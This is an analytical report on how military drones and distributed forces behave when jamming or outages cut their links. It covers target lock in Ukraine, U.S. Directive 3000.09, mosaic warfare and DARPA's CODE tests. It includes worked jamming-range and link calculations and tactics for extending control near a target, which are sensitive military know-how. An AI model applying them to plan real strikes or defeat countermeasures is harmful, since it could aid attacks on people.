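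Neither aid made a clear difference to the students' harder decisions. In one of these, a danger zone had appeared across an aircraft's route and was drifting south, so the better choice was to go round the north side. But a student who looked only at the current map couldn't tell which way the zone was moving. The timeline helped students notice that the zone had appeared, but they still had to work out from its past movement where it would be when the aircraft arrived.

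## What do armed forces let machines do when jamming cuts the link?

The operator of a supply robot can usually hope to recover the robot after an outage. A small attack drone may lose contact half a minute before impact and hit something or crash before anyone could restore the link. The usual lost-link behaviours, such as returning or circling, would abandon the attack. Armed forces have therefore looked for ways to keep contact until impact, or to let the drone complete the attack without it.

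Most of the field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of them still depend on a continuous link to a person. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, many crash or drift off course.

### Why contact fails near the target

A small drone has two radio links. Commands travel to a receiver on the drone, and video travels back to a receiver near the operator. A jammer has to overpower the wanted signal at the receiver. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so at the drone

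jamming ÷ command signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a jammer beside the target, 8 km from the operator, transmits with the same power as the operator, and the drone can receive commands until the jamming is 100 times stronger than they are. A drone flying straight at the target loses the link about 730 metres away from it, where the operator is ten times as far away as the jammer. At 20 metres per second, the drone still has 36 seconds to fly.

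The video may last longer than the control link. Its receiver is with the operator, 8 km from the jammer and almost as far from the drone, so the jamming and the video signal arrive about equally strong. A well-protected digital link could survive that, though a plain analogue picture might not. If the video survives, the operator may be watching a drone that no longer responds to commands.

A drone can lose its video link when it descends, even without a jammer. If the operator's antenna is 5 metres high and a row of 15-metre trees stands 500 metres in front of the target, the trees block the direct path once the drone drops below about 16 metres.

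### Keeping contact for longer

The simplest response is to change frequency. If the jammer doesn't cover the new one, the link works again until the enemy finds that frequency. A radio can also hop among many frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them.

A relay shortens the distance the commands have to travel. A second drone hovers closer to the target, high enough to see over the trees, and repeats the messages in both directions. The attack then needs two aircraft, and the enemy can shoot down the relay.

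The same formula gives a rough comparison:

| Situation | Distance from target when control fails | Flying time left |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link | 730 m | 36 s |
| Direct link, jammer with ten times the power | 1,920 m | 96 s |
| Direct link, jammer has to cover ten times as many frequencies | 245 m | 12 s |
| Relay 2 km from the target | 180 m | 9 s |

Real distances depend on antennas, terrain and radio design, but the table shows why changing frequency or adding a relay may help a great deal and still leave the drone without control for the last few seconds.

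Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries commands and video as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect it, and the drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to locate. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel through 20 km of fibre, so the cable adds almost no delay. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can still turn the drone away.

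A drone controlled through a fibre can fly no farther than the fibre reaches, and carrying the spool leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The fibre can catch on a tree or snap, and it leaves a trail that may lead back to the launch point. Each drone still needs a pilot.

### Letting the drone finish alone

Onboard guidance lets a drone complete the last part of its flight without the link. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers to keep it in the right place in the picture. The software gets its images directly from the camera, so they are sharper and more recent than the operator's. But the software may lose an object that passes behind a tree or into smoke, or start following something similar nearby.

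Ukrainian forces use target lock widely. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a news article based on Business Insider's reporting, cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. He says a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have target lock. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, also has it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that fits several types of drone.

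The operator has to mark the target before control fails, which is difficult from far away because the target looks so small. In a 640-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree view, a vehicle three metres across is only 1.3 pixels wide at 730 metres. A lens with a 20-degree view raises that to about 7.5 pixels, enough to show that something is there but probably too few to identify it. A relay or a frequency-hopping radio can therefore be useful even on a drone with target lock, because it lets the operator fly closer before choosing a target.

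Staffing is another reason, besides jamming, to automate the approach. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told reporters that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once. Fibre doesn't offer that advantage, so demand for autonomy may continue even where fibre defeats jamming.

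### Who chooses the target?

In Ukraine, according to Zhluktenko, software recognises the object, follows it, adjusts the route and guides the final approach, but the operator makes the final choice of target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, similarly reports that people still fly the drones by hand and neural networks steer the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable from a military point of view.

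Some Ukrainian drones can also follow a set route by comparing camera images with satellite maps, which helps when GPS is jammed. This makes the navigation autonomous but not the choice of target, as when a drone flies 50 km by itself to attack a building its operator chose.

Percentages can hide this distinction. Ukraine's defence ministry has described technology that automates up to 95% of intercepting enemy drones and leaves the operator only to designate the target, but most of the argument is about that decision.

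In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid in June 2025, drones flew deep inside Russia, where contact was unreliable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. It adds that the drones could continue after losing the signal and that their software could identify and prioritise targets within those groups. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost contact kept to a programmed route and struck their assigned targets. People made the main choice in both accounts, but the software had more discretion over which aircraft to hit in Just Security's account.

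Claims about other weapons vary in strength:

| Weapon | Who selects the target | What it can do without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet, used by Ukraine | Operator | Follow the marked target and finish the attack |
| Switchblade 600, earlier U.S. versions | Operator | Keep pursuing the selected target |
| Kargu-2, Turkish drone used in Libya | Disputed | Some analysts suggest it found and attacked targets; its maker disputes this |
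| V2U, Russia | Reportedly its software | Reportedly find, select and attack targets |

The V2U matters most here because, if it is autonomous, it would cross the line that Ukrainian operators describe. Just Security traces the claim that it is autonomous to Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious interest in how others see Russian weapons. CSIS first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The cautious reading is that Russia has used a drone that can select targets in some conditions. How often the drone has selected targets, and how often it chose correctly, is unknown.

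The evidence for Ukraine is better, but it comes largely from soldiers, officials and manufacturers. Their accounts agree on what the software does, but they don't report how often drones with target lock hit the right target compared with drones that people fly by hand or over fibre-optic cable. A success rate therefore can't be inferred from how common the feature is.

### Losing contact without an enemy

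The Hornet communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Zhluktenko notes that the signal can disappear during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive, which is when the drone is attacking. Target lock also covers this loss of signal, so a drone may need it even where there is no jamming.

Satellite networks can also fail everywhere at once. On 24 July 2025, Starlink went down around the world for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice-president, blamed a failure in the internal software that runs the core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink had failed along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without video feeds.

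An outage like this is harder to plan for than jamming, which a drone or its operator may be able to escape by moving. Units that relied on Starlink that evening could not restore their connection by changing position, and a relay drone with its own Starlink terminal would have failed too. A separate radio or fibre-optic link would have kept working.

This outage and the speed restrictions that cut off Ukrainian drones in October 2026 also complicate any rule about what a weapon may do when it is jammed. A drone can detect that messages have stopped, but it can't reliably determine whether an enemy, a software fault or a company's decision is responsible, so anything its designers permit it to do when it loses its link will be permitted in all three cases.

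### What the 2012 directive required

The main U.S. policy on such permissions is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

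The 2012 directive explicitly covered lost contact with semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". Designers had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon would not by itself select and engage a target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The rule allowed a weapon to continue its attack after contact ended if its operator had already chosen the target. A drone like the Hornet could have kept following a vehicle that its operator had marked and struck it. If the drone had lost that vehicle, the rule would have barred it from attacking another one.

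The rule also did not apply to weapons that the department classed as autonomous from the start, or to semi-autonomous weapons on crewed aircraft unless they were integrated with an unmanned platform. The directive let officials consider a weapon through the ordinary approval process if its intended use stayed within this rule and a few others. Any other weapon needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. On the most natural reading, then, a drone that chose new targets after losing contact could still be approved, but through a much harder process.

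### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no equivalent rule. The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, lists the main requirements but does not mention that the rule was removed. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters, called the update "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

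Horowitz's description is defensible, because other parts of the text do much of the same work:

| Matter | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule on lost communications | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on or integrated with unmanned platforms | No |
| Finishing an attack on a target the operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selecting a new target after losing contact | Outside the rule, so senior approval needed | Makes the weapon autonomous, so senior approval generally needed |
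| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within the limits | Stop, or seek human input before continuing | Stop, or obtain operator input before continuing |

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes now needs the senior review unless it falls under an exception, such as the one for certain defensive uses. A designer therefore can't avoid the review by calling a drone semi-autonomous if it has a second mode that chooses targets when the link drops.

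One change of wording makes the 2023 version stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not finish within the intended time to stop or "seek" more human input before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A drone without a link can seek input but can't obtain it, so if its mission allows ten minutes inside a certain area, it has to stop when the ten minutes run out.

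The deletion still removed something useful. The old rule named a specific failure and what the weapon must not do when it occurred, so an engineer could test it by switching off the radio. The remaining provisions are more general. They define a semi-autonomous weapon by what someone intends it to engage and require designers to make failures acceptably unlikely. The 2023 list of possible failures doesn't replace the missing rule, because the jamming and degraded communications it includes were already on the 2012 list, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

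The old rule covered the same weapons that normally skip the senior review. A semi-autonomous drone with no autonomous mode goes through ordinary procurement and testing. If its software sometimes switches its lock to the wrong vehicle when the link fails, the engineers and testers have to catch the fault without an explicit rule requiring them to look for it.

Some drones probably fall outside the directive. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides by hand, and give wire-guided ones as an example. An attack drone that someone steers through an optical fibre until impact seems to fit that exclusion. The case for excluding it would be much weaker if it also had target lock for use when the fibre snapped.

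### How specific is a selected target?

The 2023 directive classifies some "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch. Operators must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the weapon's sensor will encounter only the selected targets. Such a weapon may have no contact with anyone during its flight, so the operator's judgment at launch must still be correct at impact.

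Just Security gives an example of how that judgment can go out of date. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now look for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That area could also contain tanks that were never part of the formation. The directive does not count a general type of target, such as a particular model of tank, as a specific group. But a drone that can recognise the model and cannot contact its operator has little other information for identifying the original tanks.

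The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Since the directive's definition of failure includes jamming, a strict reading would require operators to be able to stop the weapon during an outage. A radio link alone can't guarantee that, so the designer would have to add a second way of communicating or make the weapon stop itself when it loses contact.

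Changing a setting can be enough to move a drone from management by consent to management by exception. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission, with an operator who can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to decide whether each attack went ahead, which is management by consent. Switching the same drone to management by exception would let it attack during an outage.

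### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026, section 3(a)). It is unclear whether the department issued a new directive and, if it did, whether the new version contains any rule about lost communications. The 2023 text had already dropped the old rule, so a revision could restore it or relax the remaining safeguards.

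The memorandum could support either course. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which might mean fewer reviews. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who has lost the link to a drone can't do that, unless the definition also covers limits set before launch. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some relevant guidance may never become public.

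Another provision is meant to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that U.S. forces depend on. Contracts might prevent a supplier from restricting a service during an operation, but they can't prevent a software fault like the one that stopped Starlink in 2025.

A week after the order, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned the deadline in a letter to the defense secretary. He asked how a revised directive would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and whether adversaries might provoke such incidents. Allied governments might withdraw U.S. access to their bases or airspace after a mistaken attack, so an enemy could gain more from provoking one than from destroying the drone.

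CSIS would broaden the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets for other machines. Otherwise, a drone that carries out an order from a distant computer might not count as autonomous. This matters during an outage because the last order the drone received may not have come from a person.

### Should a weapon need contact to attack?

The argument against requiring contact is that if every drone has to hear from its operator just before it attacks, an enemy can stop all of them with a jammer that costs far less than the drones. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as U.S. forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It places human responsibility at the moment when someone authorises the use of force, before the weapon is launched.

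The argument for keeping contact is that the person who gave the order may have been wrong, or the situation may have changed since. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, and he remembers a panicked radio call.

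Ramos uses the story to argue that machines should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but should not make them. The story partly weakens his argument, since an experienced person with good information made the mistake, and he accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. But the radio call supports keeping a link, because it let people on the ground report the error while the unit could still respond. A drone that has lost contact can't receive such a call, whether a person or a computer chose its target.

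Suppose 100 drones set out, jamming cuts the link to 60 before they attack, and an operator in contact would have good reason to call off 5% of attacks. A contact requirement would stop all 60, preventing 3 mistaken attacks but losing 57 sound ones, or 19 for every mistake. Heavier jamming would raise both numbers without changing the ratio. If operators had good reason to call off half of the attacks, the requirement would lose only one sound attack for every mistake it prevented.

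The ratio isn't enough to settle the question, because striking one ambulance may be worse than losing 19 attacks on trucks. It does show that the share of attacks an operator would call off matters more than the amount of jamming. That share probably grows with time. A pedestrian walks about 50 metres in 36 seconds, which is far enough to make an operator call off some attacks, and almost anything about the scene can change in 20 minutes.

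What a machine may do without a link also depends on the target and its surroundings. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A radar's transmissions make it easier to identify than a soldier among civilians. A sensible rule could therefore give a drone over a town less freedom and a shorter time limit than one hunting radars at sea.

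An enemy can exploit either rule. If a drone must stop its attack when it loses the link, the enemy will jam it to protect its tanks. If the drone may choose new targets after losing the link, the enemy can jam it near decoys or near people whom the attacker doesn't want to hit. The second tactic is much less useful against a drone that may only finish an attack on a target its operator has already marked.

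This gives the Ukrainian arrangement an advantage over both extremes, as long as the operator can identify the target before control fails. A stronger jammer makes that harder. With ten times the power, the jammer in the earlier example cuts control 1,920 metres from the target, where a vehicle is less than three pixels wide even through the 20-degree lens. The operator then has to use a relay, a fibre-optic cable or a much better camera, give up the attack, or let the software identify the target once the drone gets closer.

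## What does mosaic warfare assume about forces that lose contact?

Mosaic warfare assumes that groups of crewed and uncrewed units would keep working on a shared task through an outage, even when each unit had uncertain information about what the others were doing. This is much more demanding than target lock, where a drone has to operate without its operator for about half a minute.

DARPA developed the concept and sponsored a detailed study of it, *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that developed the concept.

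### Command follows the radio

Most U.S. warships and combat aircraft carry their own sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Mosaic warfare would spread these functions over a larger number of smaller, cheaper units. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. Losing a drone would matter less than losing a destroyer. A commander could also combine the units differently for each task and recombine them during the operation, so the enemy would find it hard to guess what any of them would do next.

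Mosaic warfare makes forces more dependent on communications. A sensor and a weapon on the same ship can share a cable, but they need a radio link when they are on separate vessels.

No staff could compare all the possible combinations by hand, so mosaic warfare relies on human command and machine control. People set the tasks and choose among plans, while software assigns and coordinates the units.

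Armed forces usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to support it. Under "context-centric" command, they would instead assign command based on who can reach whom. Suppose a commander has 20 units and jamming cuts off eight. The commander keeps the other 12, and a junior officer who can still reach the eight takes charge of them. The junior officer has no planning staff, so software has to do the planning.

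In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a later paper, Clark says that keeping everything networked all the time will be impractical for the foreseeable future. Context-centric command accepts this limit, which is a strength, but it doesn't fully account for units that nobody can reach. The software leaves them out of new plans, even though they may still be carrying out old ones.

### One order from start to finish

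Suppose a commander has two hours to disable an enemy radar on an island. The commander enters the task, the deadline, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software identifies the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.

The software then requests bids from those units. Each sends its position, equipment and condition, so the software may choose a more distant drone with a full tank over a nearby one that is low on fuel. The software simulates various combinations and proposes one or more plans. One plan might use three drones with cameras, two with jammers and four missile launchers. A commander who dislikes all the plans can change the task and run the software again.

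Once the commander approves a plan, the units receive their orders and set off. If they lose contact, they use their own sensors and predictions of each other's movements to stay coordinated. They report when they finish, when they find they can't, or when they meet something they were ordered to report.

The cycle therefore requires contact for the request, the bid, the order and the report. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that units may move, lose contact, or be damaged or destroyed while the commander is still deciding.

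Splitting a force into small units can make an order more or less likely to get through. Suppose each unit has a 90% chance of receiving its order. If the plan needs all nine units, the chance that every order arrives is only

0.9⁹ = 39%

If any one camera drone, any one jamming drone and any one launcher will do, the chance is

(1 − 0.1³) × (1 − 0.1²) × (1 − 0.1⁴) = 98.9%

So the mosaic force benefits from its numbers only if the plan has spare units for every function. The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently. A jammer that covers the whole group could cut off all nine units at once, including the spares.

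### Four claims about lost contact

The concept makes several claims about communications, and some of them could be true while others were false.

| Claim | Page of the CSBA study | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Units don't need continuous contact | 31 | Brief contacts come often enough for the task |
| Units carry on alone once they have a task | 31 | Each can do its part for as long as the outage lasts |
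| Software predicts what other units are doing during temporary outages | 31 and 37 | The other units behave roughly as expected |
| Orders specify well enough when to report or stop | 37 | The commander foresaw what would matter |

The claim that units don't need continuous contact is the easiest to accept, at least for some tasks. In Southern's simulation, delay did little harm to searches but a great deal of harm to attacks. Clark and colleagues also qualify the claim by saying that units will need "a level of assured information sharing". They don't specify that level, so it is hard to say how much jamming the concept could withstand.

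How long a unit can carry on alone depends on its neglect tolerance for the task, so no single figure would fit the whole force.

The claim about orders is the least developed. On pages 35 to 37, Clark and colleagues describe how a commander sets a task and when units should report. They don't explain what a unit should do if its report can't get through, or whether it needs separate permission to fire. Suppose a drone reaches the island and finds a fishing boat moored beside the radar. If the drone has lost its link, an order to report nearby civilians is useless unless it also specifies whether to wait, leave or attack.

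A commander can write such a rule in advance, but only for situations they foresee. Writing more rules also takes time, which reduces the speed that is supposed to be mosaic warfare's main advantage.

### How far could a silent unit have gone?

The claim about prediction is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Like the tanks that scattered before a drone swarm arrived, a silent unit could be anywhere within the distance it could have covered since its last report. At 100 km/h, five minutes of silence gives a radius of about 8 km. The area in which the unit could be grows with the square of the time:

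| Silence | Greatest distance at 100 km/h | Possible area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7 km | 9 km² |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 km² |
| 15 minutes | 25 km | 1,963 km² |

A drone that can see everything within 1 km would cover, at any one time, only about 1.4% of the area a unit could reach in five minutes of silence. If two units have both been silent for five minutes, the distance between them may have changed by almost 17 km.

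This is a worst case, and good software should usually do much better. If the unit is following a known road and the software can predict its speed to within 10%, the error after five minutes is only about 800 metres in either direction. Prediction is therefore useful as long as units keep to the plan.

The enemy may cause a unit both to lose contact and to change its plan. A unit that runs into a new air-defence battery is likely to turn away just as a jammer cuts its link. The other units would then predict that it was still on course when it was least likely to be.

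The software also has to determine whether a silent unit has been destroyed. Suppose the enemy destroys 10 of 100 units. If jamming silences 10% of the 90 survivors, 19 units are silent, and 53% of them have been destroyed. If jamming silences half the survivors, 55 units are silent, and only 18% of them have been destroyed. Heavier jamming therefore makes silence a weaker sign of loss, but in both cases the software can't identify which units to replace from silence alone.

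Planning software has improved a great deal since 2020, so it is now much more plausible that a machine could draft the plans. Better software would also make better guesses about a silent unit, but it can't recover information that never arrived, so the bound stays the same.

### Would a ride-sharing app survive a jammer?

Clark and colleagues compare their scheme to ride-sharing apps more than once. On page 35 they compare it to how an app matches requests to drivers, which works well because choosing a nearby driver with a suitable car is much like choosing a nearby drone with a suitable sensor.

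On page 31 they go further and say that ride-sharing apps already use the approach in which units work alone and predict each other's actions during outages. Their footnote cites a Google patent on self-driving cars that adjust to the predicted behaviour of other vehicles. A self-driving car can see the vehicles around it and quickly correct a wrong prediction, but a drone can't do this for another drone 20 km away once they have lost contact.

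A driver who loses signal in a tunnel is also easy to predict, because the car has to follow the road, the driver wants to complete the trip, and the signal returns at the other end. If something goes wrong, the passenger waits a few minutes for another car. In war, the outage may last as long as the enemy wants, and a missed rendezvous may leave an aircraft undefended.

Deception is an even bigger problem for the comparison, because an auction favours whichever bid looks best. Suppose ten drones bid for a task, and the enemy has interfered with one drone's satellite navigation so that it seems closest to the target. An auction that picks the closest bidder would choose that drone every time, while a random choice would pick it a tenth of the time.

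A designer could make the software check each bid against other evidence, such as another unit's radar, but this would require more communication, which jamming could also block.

### The CSBA wargames

CSBA ran three wargames, set in about 2035, to compare a mosaic force with a traditional one of roughly equal overall capability. In the first, U.S. forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a network of enemy sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

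The traditional team planned much as U.S. staffs do today. The mosaic team had a command group and three planning groups, which used a simplified version of the control software. The software offered them three plans at a time. The rules did not let them write their own, so if they rejected all three, they had to change the task and run the software again.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Possible combinations of sensors, commanders and weapons, third game | Much higher for the mosaic force |
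| Separate actions at the same time, second and third games | More for the mosaic teams, but the gap narrowed in the third game |
| Time to issue orders | Shorter and more consistent for the mosaic teams |
| Objectives, third game | The mosaic teams reached theirs after two of the three phases; the traditional team did not reach its own |
| Losses, third game | The mosaic force lost more units, but they cost less than a third as much in total |

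These results favour the mosaic force, but the games can't separate the effects of its design from the effects of its software. Clark and colleagues accept that the traditional team might have planned faster with its own modelling tool. The three mosaic planning groups together also had more people than the traditional team, which may have helped them plan more actions.

The gap in the number of actions narrowed because, in the third game, the traditional team let its crewed units work out more of the details themselves. Delegating to people apparently provided some of the benefit that mosaic warfare is meant to get from software.

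The players' trust in the software is also weak evidence. They tended to accept its plans without much question, but the simplified software couldn't explain them in detail, and the players couldn't substitute their own.

CSBA's games included enemy jamming, but Clark and colleagues assumed that at least one unit in each mosaic force could periodically receive directions and send back results. The other units could pass messages from neighbour to neighbour and switch to another type of signal if the enemy jammed one. The games therefore don't show what happens when a whole group loses contact. Clark and colleagues also don't report how long outages lasted or how the results changed with the amount of jamming.

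They also assumed that translation software or relay aircraft would let all the units' different radios work together. This looks more achievable since a 2020 U.S. Air Force demonstration in which STITCHES, one of the tools they had in mind, played a critical role, according to GPS Daily's *Creating cross-domain kill webs in real time* (2020). But translation doesn't overcome jamming, because a signal has to arrive before it can be translated.

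The measure of complexity also does not account for jamming. It is the natural logarithm of the number of ways to combine a sensor, a commander and a weapon. A group with four sensors, two commanders and five weapons has 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations and a score of 3.7. Each combination needs a link from the sensor to the commander and another from the commander to the weapon. If each link works half the time, only about ten combinations are available on average, which would give a score of 2.3, but the group would still score 3.7 as Clark and colleagues define the measure.

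Finally, the enemy followed a script, which the organisers could adjust, so no opposing player was trying to find the mosaic force's weak points. Clark and colleagues say that the games could not show whether the force's complexity confused an enemy commander, and that their research is "not intended to conclusively prove" that the concept would give U.S. forces a lasting advantage.

### Games against live opponents

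An article with the same main title, by Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), describes two other series of games, in which people played the enemy. Neither author is disinterested, since Jensen was an officer in an Army Reserve command that helped run the games and Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA.

In one series, students from Marine Corps University had to delay an enemy that outnumbered them five to one. They played six games with a conventional Marine force and then six with a mosaic force that was half uncrewed systems. In the mosaic games, the enemy lost key equipment every time and its formation broke into smaller, less connected groups. Jensen and Paschkewitz don't give comparable results for the conventional games, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

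The other series is more relevant to lost contact because it included jamming, false signals and radio relays. Teams of two to five officers played a tournament of 30 one-hour urban combat games. They had a prototype planning tool, but the number of uncrewed systems and the need to manage radio signals tended to overwhelm them. Teams that failed to use the force's flexibility fell back on conventional tactics and suffered heavy losses.

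The more successful teams simplified the problem, usually by advancing along only two routes and giving extra radio relays to their main attack. They also tended to include a specialist in communications or electronic warfare.

This weakens the case for context-centric command, which would put small teams in charge of whatever forces they could contact and rely on software to make up for the missing staff. The result isn't decisive, because the tool was a prototype and most players had no experience of thinking about radio signals in this way. Better software and training might well help, but a commander can't count on having a radio specialist in every group that jamming cuts off.

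The most effective deception was to imitate a headquarters' radio traffic so that the enemy couldn't find the real one. Other tricks failed because the enemy didn't notice them. A mosaic force that hopes to confuse its opponent with complexity has the same problem, because complexity can't confuse an enemy who doesn't see it.

### CODE, a test with real aircraft

DARPA built the software for its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme for aircraft with poor communications. Earlier drones went back to their last programmed mission when they lost contact. With CODE, a group of drones would share information and adapt its plan under one person's supervision.

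In *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), DARPA describes its three-week series of ground and flight tests in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones received objectives from a human commander, then searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences. Some targets appeared without warning. The aircraft had no satellite navigation, and their communications were cut or degraded for extended periods.

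In February 2019, the team flew a final demonstration with six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft achieved their objectives even when communications were down.

These flights are better evidence than the CSBA games that machines can carry on with a task after losing their commander. The aircraft were real, and the loss of communications was part of the test. But DARPA doesn't report success rates or the length of the outages, and the final demonstration had only four runs. Even if all four succeeded completely, that would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, since

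0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The aircraft were also stand-ins with about a tenth of the planned aircraft's speed and performance, and DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match. If the planned aircraft flew at 800 km/h, it would cover 67 km during a five-minute outage, while a stand-in would cover 6.7 km. Its companions would therefore have much more trouble predicting its position than in the test, unless DARPA also made the test outages longer.

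CODE provides less evidence about prediction because the aircraft appear to have kept exchanging some information with each other. A group that loses contact with its commander can still coordinate if its members can communicate, but they have to guess if they lose contact with each other too. The published accounts don't separate the two cases.

The programme also handled the approval of attacks in two ways. DARPA's *CODE*, a summary of the programme, describes drones that recommend actions for a supervisor to approve or reject, which is management by consent. In the tests, however, the drones continued without live human direction when communications failed, and their targets included some that had just appeared. A real weapon that did this would raise the questions about new targets that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 addresses.

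The tests were easier than DARPA's original aim, which was for one person to command a team of drones against an "active, unpredictable adversary" (DARPA, 2016). A target that appears without warning tests how the software responds to unexpected events, but a human opponent could also learn where the drones relied on their radios and jam them there.

A related DARPA programme developed planning aids for pilots and the people who direct air battles. According to DARPA's *Distributed Battle Management*, much of the earlier work on planning software had assumed reliable communications. BAE Systems reports a successful 11-day test with seven live flights, but it made some of the software being tested, and its account adds little to the evidence from CODE.

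### Fighting well on a bad network

Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist, starts from the same problem but puts more weight on training and organisation. In *More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty, 2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he argues that U.S. forces can't regain the information advantage they had in the 1991 Gulf War and should instead seek "degradation dominance". This means fighting well enough with damaged communications while doing comparable damage to the enemy's, so that the enemy loses confidence in a quick victory.

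CNAS ran more than ten wargames set in 2030, with people playing China and Russia. Those players usually attacked U.S. communications and command systems in a fairly consistent order. They gained an advantage in nearly every scenario where the U.S. players used current methods.

Dougherty recommends that U.S. forces learn to switch between two ways of working:

| | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent damage to the network | Keep working on a damaged one |
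| Control | Through the chain of command | Directly between units |
| Whom a commander controls | Fixed by the commander's level | Depends on reliable communications |
| Targeting | Precise | Good enough |

Dougherty's proposal is partly an argument for context-centric command, which has a lot in common with the loose column. He also wants networks that translate between different radios and software that reduces the burden on junior commanders. He mainly objects to the Pentagon's ambition to connect every sensor to every weapon, which he thinks requires more communication than a war with China or Russia would allow. An article in War on the Rocks proposes connecting enough sensors to enough weapons instead.

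Computer modelling for CNAS gave some support to loose methods. In a simulated war in Latvia, units using them found more of the moving Russian forces and delivered more weapons against them than units under the existing hierarchy did. The gains were modest, since the published results for moving targets span less than 15 percentage points. Loose methods brought no significant benefit against fixed targets, such as ports and airfields, because these stay in place while a request goes up one chain of command and down another.

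Some CNAS players used good-enough targeting, covering a whole area with cheaper weapons, including cluster munitions, instead of aiming precisely. Dougherty says that forces would need rules to avoid excessive civilian casualties. In a mosaic force that had lost contact, this method could also hit friendly units. If a unit has been silent for five minutes and could be anywhere within 8 km, a commander can't safely bombard the area around its last known position.

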